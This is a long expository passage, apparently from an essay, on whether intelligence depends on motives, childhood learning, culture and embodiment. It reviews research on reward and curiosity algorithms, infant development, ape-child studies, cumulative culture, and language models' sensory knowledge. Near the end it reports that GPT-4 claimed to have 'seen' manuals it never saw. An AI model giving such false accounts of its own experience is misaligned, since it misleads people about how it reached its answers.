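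If the orthogonality thesis is true, human needs are not part of intelligence in Bostrom's sense. But the thesis only covers which minds are possible, so giving an agent needs might still be the only practical way to make it intelligent.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hypothesised that trying to maximise a reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. A squirrel that has to avoid hunger, for example, needs to recognise nuts, crack them, remember where it has buried them and deal with rivals, so it doesn't have to be given a separate objective for each ability.

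Even an odd reward might be enough for intelligence to develop. Suppose an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it may have to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues therefore agree with the critics that intelligence develops to serve a motive, but they don't think the motive has to be a biological need. Ma and Narayanan broadly agree, but say the reward must be grounded in real-world usefulness.

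The hypothesis is plausible, but learning from reward alone may take an enormous amount of experience. Evolution took billions of years to produce people, and the paper doesn't establish how much experience an artificial agent would need. Language models also learn a great deal by predicting text before anyone rewards them for achieving goals, a shortcut that works because people with motives wrote the text.

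Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number represents several motives poorly. Simon's gentleman shows the difficulty. If his reward is the amount of beef minus a penalty for theft, he will steal a big enough joint. You could fix this by giving him no reward for stolen beef, and the reward would still be a single number, so one number can represent more kinds of motive than it first seems. But the agent can't tell from a low number whether the beef was stolen or overcooked. If its priorities change, it may have to relearn what it could have read immediately from a separate score for each motive.

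### Curiosity as an algorithm

Children explore when nobody is rewarding them. Minsky pointed out that children playing with sand usually want to fill the pail and seldom try to improve how they learn, because the benefit comes much later. Simon had discussed experiments in which animals learned things that didn't serve their current goals, mainly when they had no pressing needs. A programmer can encourage this kind of learning by rewarding it immediately.

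The simplest method rewards surprise. The program predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its error:

reward = prediction error

A curiosity reward draws an agent towards things it can't yet predict. Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017) applied a version of this to the video game Super Mario Bros. in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. Without any points from the game, their agent learned to get through about 30% of the first level. Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried curiosity alone in 54 environments, mostly games. They found that agents could learn to avoid dying without a built-in need to survive or a penalty for death. Death sends the player back to the start, which the agent can already predict, so it gets less reward there.

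The known weakness of this method is random noise. Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel, which brought up a random picture. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so it could keep collecting reward by changing channels. As a result, it learned to reach the end of the maze much more slowly.

A better method rewards learning progress:

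reward = earlier prediction error − later prediction error

Suppose an agent spends an hour on each of three activities.

| Activity | Error at the start | Error after an hour | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watching random noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Playing with a new toy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An agent that sought to improve its predictions would play with the toy until it could predict it perfectly, then move on, whereas an agent that sought large prediction errors would watch the noise. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding this kind of progress in the early 1990s. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues tried it on a robot dog on a play mat in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). The dog began with unfocused movements and eventually spent its time biting the toy it could bite and hitting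 the one it could hit, although nobody had set it those tasks.

Babies may follow a similar rule. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2012) found that seven- and eight-month-old infants were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising. But progress is hard to measure in a complicated environment, because the agent has to judge whether it is getting better at predicting the same kind of thing. An agent that chooses what to learn this way can also make steady progress on something useless, such as memorising a telephone directory, because these algorithms don't assess whether something is worth knowing.

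### Does a supplied objective count as a motive?

Programmers wrote these curiosity rules, just as somebody would have to choose the reward for pebbles, so critics may say that the motive belongs to the programmer. But if a motive must ultimately be self-chosen, people don't have any either, because evolution gave them their hunger and curiosity.

Whether a supplied objective is enough depends on what the critic thinks motives are for. On the constitutive reading, caring about things is part of intelligence, so an objective counts only if the system really cares about achieving it. Bruiger would say that no present program cares in this way, however well it performs. As with the enactive view, no prediction about test scores follows from this reading.

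On the causal reading, motives are necessary for acquiring intelligence. A supplied objective can then replace a motive if it makes a system learn the same things. Curiosity algorithms already do this in games and simple robots, though these results are far from showing that they could produce anything like a human mind. The trained system may also pursue something other than the objective. For example, evolution favoured people who had more surviving children, but people evolved desires for sex and company, which many now satisfy while using contraception.

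On the practical reading, a machine needs motives to do everything people do, including deciding what to work on. The breadth of the objective then matters more than who supplied it. A program built to win at chess doesn't have to decide whether chess is worth playing. An employee told to make a company profitable didn't choose her aim either, but she still has to decide which problems deserve her time. A machine that could do this as well as she does would answer the practical objection, even if it had never needed anything.

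## The case that human intelligence comes from childhood and from other people

An employee who can judge which problems deserve her time has usually spent about twenty years learning, much of it from other people. Some researchers think this history explains human intelligence better than any general ability to solve problems. Developmental psychologists emphasise years of childhood play and practice, and many anthropologists and primatologists what people get from one another. Most of their claims are about what causes intelligence, though some people also conclude that intelligence itself is social.

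### Six lessons from babies

Turing wanted to start with a child's mind because he hoped it would be nearly blank. The psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser also recommended starting with a baby, but for a different reason. As Smith and Gasser (2005) argued in *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, a baby's body, surroundings and companions do much of the work of making it intelligent. They offered six lessons to people who want to build intelligent machines:

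1. Use several senses at once. Nine-month-olds find it harder to get a toy out of a transparent box with an opening on one side than out of an opaque one, because they reach straight for the toy. Babies who had played with transparent buckets at home for a month quickly found the opening.
2. Develop gradually. Babies of eight to ten months who have repeatedly found a toy in one place will reach there again, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. They stop making this mistake when they start to move around by themselves.
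3. Let the physical world do some of the work. Suppose a toddler plays with one toy on the right of a table and another on the left. If an adult later draws her attention to the empty right side and says "dax", she takes "dax" to be the name of the toy that was there.
4. Explore. When researchers tie a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile, the baby kicks aimlessly, discovers that kicking moves the mobile, and kicks more.
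5. Learn from other people. One parent, pulling out a toy tape measure for a child, stretched the word "pull" to match the movement.
6. Learn a language. A toddler who knows enough words like "ball" and "cup" can work out that names for solid objects usually go with shape. She can then apply a new name to the right things after hearing it once.

Some of these experiments are good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed what the babies experienced. Babies who played with opaque buckets still failed with the transparent box. Babies who could not yet crawl began to find the hidden toy earlier if researchers put them in wheeled walkers. But the experiments show that an experience helps babies develop a particular skill sooner, not that intelligence requires that experience.

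The first lesson even suggests that many experiences are replaceable. Smith and Gasser point out that blind children develop spatial concepts comparable to those of sighted children, because they also learn about space through sound, touch and movement. Children with spinal muscular atrophy who never crawled have normal intelligence, which also suggests that other experiences can replace a missing one.

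Smith and Gasser also think the order of experiences matters. If researchers open a kitten's eyes early, its sense of smell and its ability to coordinate smell with sight develop abnormally. Some neural networks have failed to learn a task from all the examples at once but succeeded when they got easy examples first. These results suggest that a gradual childhood can help learning. They don't establish that every intelligent system needs one, since these networks only sometimes failed when they didn't get easy examples first.

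### How much practice a toddler gets

Karen Adolph and colleagues at New York University measured how much experience goes into learning to walk. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), they reported that toddlers aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. New walkers fell about as often as expert crawlers but travelled farther and faster, which may be why babies give up crawling even though it already works.

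*Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (Jarrett, 2012) describes a study in which researchers filmed 151 infants in a playroom. The average toddler covered 701 metres in an hour. Six hours a day at that rate would mean about 14,000 steps and 100 falls daily, or more than 400,000 steps a month. These totals are rough, because toddlers may be more active in a playroom than they usually are at home. Their practice is also varied, since they walk in short bursts and seldom in a straight line.

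This matters for definitions like Chollet's, which reward efficient learning. An adult who learns a new dance in an hour looks very efficient, but less so if you also count the millions of steps she took as a child. Chollet's formula allows for childhood experience, but comparing a machine's training with an adult's afternoon of practice leaves out most of the adult's training.

### What babies may know from the start

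Practice may not explain everything babies know. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that people have inborn core knowledge, a few simple systems for reasoning about objects, agents, number and space. Her work influenced Chollet's list of the knowledge that a fair intelligence test may assume test-takers already have.

Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them. In *Origins of knowledge* (1992), Spelke and colleagues used this tendency to test what babies as young as two and a half months expect. A ball rolled behind a screen towards a barrier. When the researchers removed the screen, the babies looked longer if the ball was on the far side of the barrier, which it could have reached only by passing through the barrier. Slightly older babies did not look longer when a falling ball stopped in mid-air. Spelke concluded that babies understand very early that objects are solid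 and move along continuous paths, and learn about gravity later.

Babies begin to reach for things at three or four months, so the youngest babies in these experiments could not have learned about solid objects by handling them. But they had been watching the world for ten weeks and might have learned from that. Experiments with newly hatched chicks help here, because researchers can control everything a chick has seen. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara found in 2011 that chicks with almost no experience of hidden objects look for a missing object behind a screen big enough to hide it rather than one that is too small. So at least some animals get such knowledge from evolution, though the same may not be true of human babies.

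Long looks are harder to interpret. Two-year-olds often search for a rolling ball on the wrong side of a barrier, even though much younger babies seem surprised to see it there. If babies know that balls can't pass through walls, they still don't reliably use that knowledge to search at age two. Smith and Gasser's transparent-box example suggests that play helps children learn to do so.

Core knowledge therefore probably gives babies a start but not a full understanding. It is also a problem for Turing's idea that a child's mind is like a mostly blank notebook. If evolution gave babies some knowledge, a machine that starts without it has to get it from its programmers or learn it from data. Either might work, so Spelke's case does not show that an inborn system is part of what intelligence is.

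### Childhood as a time to explore

Even with a good start, human children depend on adults for much longer than other apes do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks this long dependence is useful. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020) starts from the choice between trying something new and sticking with what you know. A diner who always orders her favourite dish never finds a better one, but if she always tries something new, she gets many bad dinners. It makes sense to explore first and exploit what you have learned later. But exploring takes time and energy, and somebody has to feed the explorer in the meantime. On Gopnik's account, parents do this during childhood.

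She compares the process to simulated annealing, a method computer scientists use to search for good solutions. The program starts with large random changes, often accepting ones that make the solution worse, and gradually shifts to small improvements. If it shifts too soon, it can get stuck on a mediocre solution.

Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues found some support for this in 2014. They showed four- and five-year-olds and adults a machine that lit up when certain blocks were on it. Some participants first saw examples in which it took two blocks together to light the machine. The children then readily applied this unusual rule to new blocks, but the adults tended to assume that a single block was responsible. That assumption is usually sensible, because one switch is normally enough to turn on a light, but here it made the adults worse than the children at learning how the machine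 worked.

Anthropological evidence suggests a different use for childhood. As Pinker (2010) reports in *The cognitive niche*, men in hunter-gatherer societies don't produce as many calories as they consume until they are 18. Their output peaks at 32, stays level until 45 and then declines gradually until 65. Pinker takes this to mean that hunting depends on knowledge and that childhood is an apprenticeship for it. Childhood could serve both this purpose and the exploration Gopnik describes, but they require different kinds of learning, because an apprentice mainly has to learn what his elders already know, while an explorer may discover something they don't.

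Gopnik's account explains why a species might benefit from a long childhood, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system must have one. A program can explore widely and then narrow its search without parents or a body, as simulated annealing does. Her argument is a stronger objection to the view that a machine will become intelligent by pursuing one fixed reward as efficiently as possible from the start.

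### Children against apes

Young chimpanzees also play and explore, so this can't be the whole difference between them and us. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, communicating with them and understanding what they want, and that children use these skills to absorb the knowledge of their group. Most distinctively human abilities, including mathematics, would then come from this knowledge, and a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of them.

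The rival general intelligence hypothesis holds that our larger brains make us better at learning, remembering and reasoning about everything. If that were right, young children should beat apes by about as much on physical problems as on social ones. If the cultural hypothesis is right, there should be an age, before school has much effect, at which children are no better than apes at physical problems but already much better at social ones.

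Herrmann and colleagues tested 105 German children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre and were used to people. Each participant spent three to five hours over several days on tasks such as tracking a hidden reward, choosing the larger of two amounts and following someone's gaze. In one social learning task, an experimenter showed them how to get something out of a tube. The children followed the demonstration, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

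The table gives the average percentage of correct responses. "Theory of mind" here means following someone's gaze and working out what someone is trying to do.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
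| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The overall pattern is what the cultural hypothesis predicts, but it depends heavily on a few tasks. The social learning score comes from only three trials. Without it, the social gap between children and chimpanzees falls from 38 points to about 20. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees have almost the same causality score only because of one trial, in which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children succeeded in using a stick to reach a reward. On the other three causality tasks, children averaged about 80% and chimpanzees about 63%.

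Herrmann and colleagues noticed this and conceded that the special human ability may be to understand hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as just one kind. That ability would be much closer to general problem solving than to a special social skill. Guessing also complicates the comparison, because participants could succeed by luck in 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which tends to make differences on the physical side look smaller.

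Critics may also object that humans designed and ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same tasks found no sign that it mattered whether apes dealt with humans or other apes, and that the children were shyer than the apes. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about shyness, but a German toddler and an orphaned chimpanzee are still not equally familiar with human games.

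Their comparison with dogs counts against the hypothesis more than they suggest. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, presumably because people bred them to live with us. Yet dogs have not built up a technology of their own, so being good with people is not enough to produce one.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten compared young chimpanzees with three- and four-year-old children in 2005. An adult showed both groups how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. The adult first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing useful, then used it to pull the reward out through a hole in the front. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees usually copied both actions. When it was transparent, they could see the stick hit a barrier under the top hole, and they mostly skipped that step. The children copied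 both actions with both boxes.

The chimpanzees did better, judged as problem solvers. But in everyday life a child often can't tell which steps matter, and neither can the adult she is copying. Bitter manioc, a root that many people eat, contains cyanide. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, extensive soaking and toasting can make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious harm over time. A clever cook who skipped a step might see no ill effects for years.

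Researchers disagree about why children copy so faithfully. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* describes one theory, that babies are born with a tendency to prioritize information from someone who looks at them, responds to them and uses baby talk. Other explanations are that children assume adults have reasons for what they do, or that they just want to do things the way their group does. Horner and Whiten's results fit all three explanations.

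In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children could build on what they had learned. Their puzzle box had three stages, each of which required the previous one and gave a better reward. The solver had to slide a door, then press a button to slide it farther, then turn a dial to slide it farther still. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin had reached it after even longer. Within two and a half hours, at least two children had reached it in five of the eight groups of three- and four-year-olds.

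The children told each other what to do, copied each other and gave away some of the stickers they won. The children who received the most help got the furthest. The researchers saw no teaching of this kind among the chimpanzees and monkeys, and hardly any sharing. This is good evidence that social learning helped, but weaker evidence that it explains the whole gap between the children and the animals, because children who talk and help more may also be quicker to understand the box.

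Recent experiments have narrowed the gap between humans and other animals a little. In 2024, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn to open a two-step puzzle box by watching a trained bee, although no bee had managed it alone. The same year, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues found that chimpanzees could learn a skill from a trained companion that none had discovered in three months with the equipment. In both cases people had to train the first animal. Other species can sometimes learn what they couldn't invent, but there is no good evidence that they build up long chains of improvements as people do.

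### Stranded explorers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks we greatly overestimate how much of our success comes from individual reasoning. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) ask the reader to imagine being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. Winter temperatures average between −25°C and −35°C. There are no trees to burn, so you need a lamp that burns seal fat, and to get the fat you need to know how to find a seal's breathing hole and wait beside it with a harpoon.

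You will also need a bow to hunt caribou. People elsewhere make long bows from springy wood such as yew, but the Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler. They made short bows that were thin from front to back, wide near the centre and curved backwards when unstrung. They lashed a web of sinew to the back, because sinew withstands stretching much better than wood. One person would probably starve before thinking of all this.

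Henrich and his co-authors treat the fates of European explorers as a natural experiment. Sir John Franklin's ships became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846. His men had an extensive library and three years' supply of food, but they all died. The Netsilik people had lived there for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

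The comparison is imperfect. Franklin set out with well over a hundred men and Amundsen with six, and a hundred men are much harder to feed from the land. Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning had also weakened Franklin's crew. Their failure is still evidence against the idea that a person of normal intelligence can quickly work out how to live anywhere.

### Knowledge that disappears

If the knowledge belongs to the group, a group should be able to lose it. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. Custom required the survivors to bury people's possessions with them. For about forty years the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows, although they remembered that these had existed. In about 1862, migrants from Baffin Island showed them how to make the tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately.

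This is better evidence than Franklin's expedition. The survivors were used to the Arctic and knew which tools they had lost. They took up the tools as soon as someone showed them how, so a lack of need or materials can't easily explain the forty-year gap.

Henrich's most famous case is more doubtful. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia around the end of the last ice age. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians numbered perhaps 4,000 and had an unusually simple set of tools. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that their descendants stopped doing both. In 2004, Henrich attributed the losses to the population's small size.

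In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their model by luck or a useful mistake. The average level of skill changes each generation by

change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much the copies vary, N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln is the natural logarithm. The gain increases with N because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few.

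For example, suppose a skill has α = 9 and β = 1. In a population of 10,000, the average level of skill rises by about 0.79 each generation. In a population of 4,000, it falls by about 0.13, although nobody there is less intelligent. It takes about 4,550 people to maintain the skill. An easier skill, with α = 7, could survive among about 620 people.

The model shows that isolation could cause such losses, but not that it did in Tasmania. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that differences in foragers' tools depend on the growing season and how often people move, not on population. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological evidence generally doesn't support a link between population size and cultural complexity. Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up fish because getting seals and other foods was a better use of their time. People who stop fishing have no reason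 to keep making fishing gear, so a shorter list of tools doesn't necessarily mean they lost knowledge.

Laboratory experiments give Henrich's general idea more support. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups were better at keeping the complicated designs. But a game that lasts less than an hour can't show what happened over thousands of years. How a population is connected may matter as much as its size. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace human culture to the way hunter-gatherers live with unrelated people and often move between camps, which brings together ideas from different groups.

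Henrich's main conclusion, that much of what looks like individual problem solving uses knowledge learned from other people, doesn't depend on the Tasmanian case. Someone who fixes a bicycle may reason well about the chain, but she didn't invent gears, spanners or the idea of turning a bolt. Crediting the whole repair to her intelligence would be a mistake, like crediting Deep Blue with its programmers' intelligence.

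### The cognitive niche

Steven Pinker replies that somebody had to invent the gears. He thinks our ancestors evolved to fill what he calls the cognitive niche, a way of life based on reasoning about causes, cooperating and sharing knowledge through language. Animals and plants evolve defences such as speed and poison over many generations, but people can work out how to defeat them within a lifetime, by making traps or cooking the poison away. Pinker thinks people do this with intuitive theories of objects, living things and other minds, and he cites Spelke's work for the theory of objects.

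His example is armadillo hunting among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, as the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described it. The hunters smoke the animal out with a slow-burning crust from old termite nests, seal the other exits of its burrow and listen at the ground for movement. Once, they dug several holes without finding the armadillo. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it to make a noise, and the others dug where they heard it and found the animal at the first attempt. The men had probably learned most of the method from earlier generations, but somebody seems to have improvised the use of the vine.

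Pinker, unlike Herrmann and colleagues, argues that people think abstractly by reusing mental abilities that evolved for dealing with space and force. We speak of a meeting going from three to four o'clock, as if it moved, and of a person forcing herself to go, as if one part of her pushed another. An object that moves from X to Y is no longer at X, just as Michael no longer owns a book he has given to Lisa. Because the logic is similar, a mind that can reason about movement can learn to reason about ownership and eventually about variables in science. Pupils may get these comparisons from teachers and earlier scientists, but they must be able to follow them.

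The origin of a sign language in Nicaragua also gives this argument some support. Deaf children who had no common language began to meet at new schools there in the late 1970s, and within a few years they had created a sign language that their teachers did not know. They couldn't have inherited it from their culture, but they needed one another to create it, since deaf people who grow up without other signers usually develop only a limited system of gestures.

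### Why copying alone is not enough

Pinker says sharing knowledge reduces the effort of learning it, because one person's discovery can benefit everyone. Boyd and colleagues accept that copying takes little effort, but deny that this alone would make a population better adapted. Suppose finding out which plants are safe brings a benefit of 10 but takes effort equal to 4, so a person who finds out for herself gains 6. The first few imitators copy her without that effort and gain nearly 10, so imitation spreads. But as more people copy other copiers, more of their information is out of date, and the gain from imitation falls. Imitation stops spreading when imitators also gain 6 on average, and everybody is then no better off than before anyone imitated.

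Copying helps the whole group only if it also helps the group produce better information. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- People can rely on their own judgement when the evidence is clear and copy when it is not.
- They can start from a good design and make a small improvement, which is much easier than designing a bow from nothing.
- They can copy whoever is most successful, and combine one person's bow with another's way of attaching the sinew, without knowing why either works.

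The third way needs very little reasoning, and this is Boyd and colleagues' main disagreement with Pinker. He thinks technology improves mainly because some people understand it, while they think a population can end up with tools that nobody in it understands.

A case from Greenland fits both accounts, because one hunter reasoned about a problem and others solved it by accident. In 1824 Jens Reimer wanted to fire a gun from his kayak, which kept veering off course while he took aim. He tried trailing a line behind it, which failed, and then fixed a plate to the stern like the rudder of a European ship, which worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, but their rudders were so crude that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and they found that this kept the kayak steady.

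### What would separate the two accounts

If Pinker is right, at least some users of a good tool or custom should understand why it works. Boyd and colleagues cite food taboos in Fiji that stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating fish likely to contain toxins. The women follow the same taboos but give quite different reasons. This is good evidence that a useful custom can survive without a shared explanation. It doesn't show how the custom began, and somebody may once have noticed who fell ill after eating the fish.

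In a 2019 experiment, Derex and colleagues followed a technology from the beginning. They asked people to position four weights on the spokes of a wheel so that it would roll down a track as fast as possible. Each person had five attempts and could see the last two attempts of the person before. The wheels got faster over a chain of five people, but the later people understood the physics no better than the earlier ones. In another version, people could also pass on a written theory. The theories did not make the wheels any faster, and often stopped the next person from trying a better arrangement.

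This result favours the cultural niche account for problems like the wheel, where people can make small adjustments and immediately see whether they help. Pinker's account should do better where a half-finished solution is useless, as with a trap that either closes or doesn't. An experiment comparing the two kinds of problem would be more informative than another wheel experiment.

Genetic evidence is less decisive than Pinker hoped. He predicted that genes with particular effects on intelligence, language or social behaviour would show signs of natural selection, and cited FOXP2, a gene that affects speech. In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues studied a more diverse sample of people and found no evidence of recent selection on FOXP2. Even clear signs of selection would not support Pinker over his critics, because Boyd and colleagues also expect that culture favoured bigger brains that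 could learn and store more cultural knowledge.

Pinker's claim that learners have to be able to reason has better support. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* finds that social learning reliably develops only among agents of middling capacity. Less capable agents know too little to be worth copying, and more capable ones can easily learn alone. It also notes that cumulative culture seems to appear only above some threshold of individual problem solving. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* points out that real learning usually combines learning from others with learning alone. An apprentice, for example, watches an expert, tries the task himself and gets corrections.

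The best conclusion is that individual reasoning is necessary for human culture but explains much less of what people can do than it seems to. Chimpanzees can reason about sticks and boxes but live in only a small part of the world. People, whose brains are all roughly the same, have lived almost everywhere for thousands of years with very different tools.

### Is intelligence itself social?

None of this shows that other people are part of a person's intelligence, and not just its source. If they were, an adult who had learned to read, count and plan would become less intelligent when left alone on an island. She would certainly accomplish less there, but she would not be less intelligent, because she could still do all three.

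A defender of the constitutive claim could reply that the intelligent thing is the group. The Inuit population, rather than any single hunter, designed the bow over many generations, and so met the goal of hunting caribou with poor materials. By Legg and Hutter's definition, a group that acts together could score higher than any of its members. This is coherent, but it changes the question from whether a person or a machine can be intelligent to whether a group can. A clever group also need not have clever members. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that group living can make life less uncertain and so reduce an animal's need to think.

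The causal claim is much better supported, at least for people. Without other people, a child would have no number words, no writing and almost none of the methods she uses to solve problems. But she needs their knowledge, which she might in principle get in some other way. Language models already get a great deal of it from text, though text may not supply all of it. Boyd and colleagues report that in many small societies adults rarely explain what they are doing and discourage children from asking. The children learn by watching and then practising with toy versions of the tools. Much of what they learn may therefore never have been put into words.

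## Can machines learn without a body what people learn with one?

Much of what people never put into words concerns their senses and muscles. We seldom explain how hard to squeeze an egg, because almost everyone we talk to has held one. If the meaning of a word depends on sensing and moving, a system that learns from text should do badly with what an egg feels like, even if it does well with "justice" or "inflation". People who think text is enough expect a smaller gap, because we talk constantly about what we see, touch and do, and a system might recover much of that experience from our language.

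These predictions mainly test the causal claim, because the constitutive claim doesn't predict any particular score.

### Rating words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four language models rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six covered the senses, such as how much you experience a flower by smelling it. The other five covered movements of different parts of the body.

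Two people never agree perfectly about such things, so the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
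| Sensory (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The overall pattern is what the critics predicted. But GPT-4 did much better than the other models. On sight, touch, and hand and arm movements, its answers agreed with an individual's at least as well as other people's answers did.

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 gained most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely tied to sight, such as how easily a word brings a picture to mind, and least on scales such as taste, as we would expect if images helped. The strength of a scale's tie to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. The newer models probably differed from the older ones in many other ways, so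 this is not a controlled test. If images explain the gains, the gains are evidence against the need for a body, because a model can learn from photographs without moving.

The researchers acknowledge two possible explanations for the poor results on movement. People may describe their movements less often than what they see, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. Only the second would support the critics, and we can't tell from the ratings which is right.

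All four models are now several years old. Larger models tend to agree with people more closely on such ratings, but when they produce words freely, they still don't draw on sensory and social experience as people do. The ratings are also a limited test of understanding. Someone who has never been able to smell can still tell you that people experience roses by smelling them. A model could likewise score high without knowing what a rose smells like, or score low and still reason well about roses.

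### What blind people know about appearance

People born blind provide a cleaner comparison, because they lack one sense but share most other experiences with sighted people. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked sighted adults and 20 adults blind from birth to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The two groups' piles correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

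The sighted participants found colour the easiest to put into words and shape the hardest. If blind people mainly remembered what sighted people had told them, they should have done best with colour, but they didn't. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. If you know that a robin is a bird, you can work out that it has wings and feathers, but you can't work out its colour, because some birds are white, like swans, and others are black, like crows.

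In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied that colours may be easy to describe when a researcher asks, but people who can see a crow have little reason to mention that it is black. If so, the low figure for colour reflects what people bother to say more than what language could convey.

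The group averages also hide how much the blind participants' knowledge varied. When participants ranked animals by size, the blind and sighted groups' average rankings were nearly identical. But individual blind participants agreed with a reference group of sighted people only about 50% of the time, compared with 81% for individual sighted participants.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind people, sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. Some, like a book of fairy tales, benefit from being colourful, while others, like an instruction manual, don't. Individual sighted people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.59 for individual blind people's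 estimates. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.50 with those of individual blind and sighted people.

The blind participants often reasoned from an object's purpose, saying for example that bright colours hold a child's attention. GPT-4 gave similar explanations, but it also described manuals "I've seen" when it had never seen any, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers.

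These results are strong evidence against the claim that you have to see things to learn how they look. They are weaker evidence against the need for a body, because the blind participants could touch a book and feel how big a dog is. GPT-4 had none of these experiences and its results were still fairly close to people's, though it learned from far more text than anyone could read.

### Learning words from a child's point of view

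Another way to test the causal claim is to give a machine some of what a child sees and hears, without the child's ability to act. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1% of the child's waking life.

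The model had two neural networks. One turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and the other did the same for what somebody was saying at the time. Training made the lists more similar if the frame and the words occurred together, and less similar if they didn't. Leaving out a scaling constant, the model's confidence that frame *i* belongs with utterance *i* is

exp(similarity of frame *i* and utterance *i*) ÷ sum of exp(similarity of frame *i* and utterance *j*) over every utterance *j* in the batch

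Suppose a frame showing a ball has a similarity of 2 to "throw the ball", 1 to "get your shoes" and 0 to "time for bed". The model's confidence in the right match is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 67%. Training adjusts both networks to push this figure towards 100%. Over many examples, the numbers for "ball" move closer to the numbers for frames showing balls.

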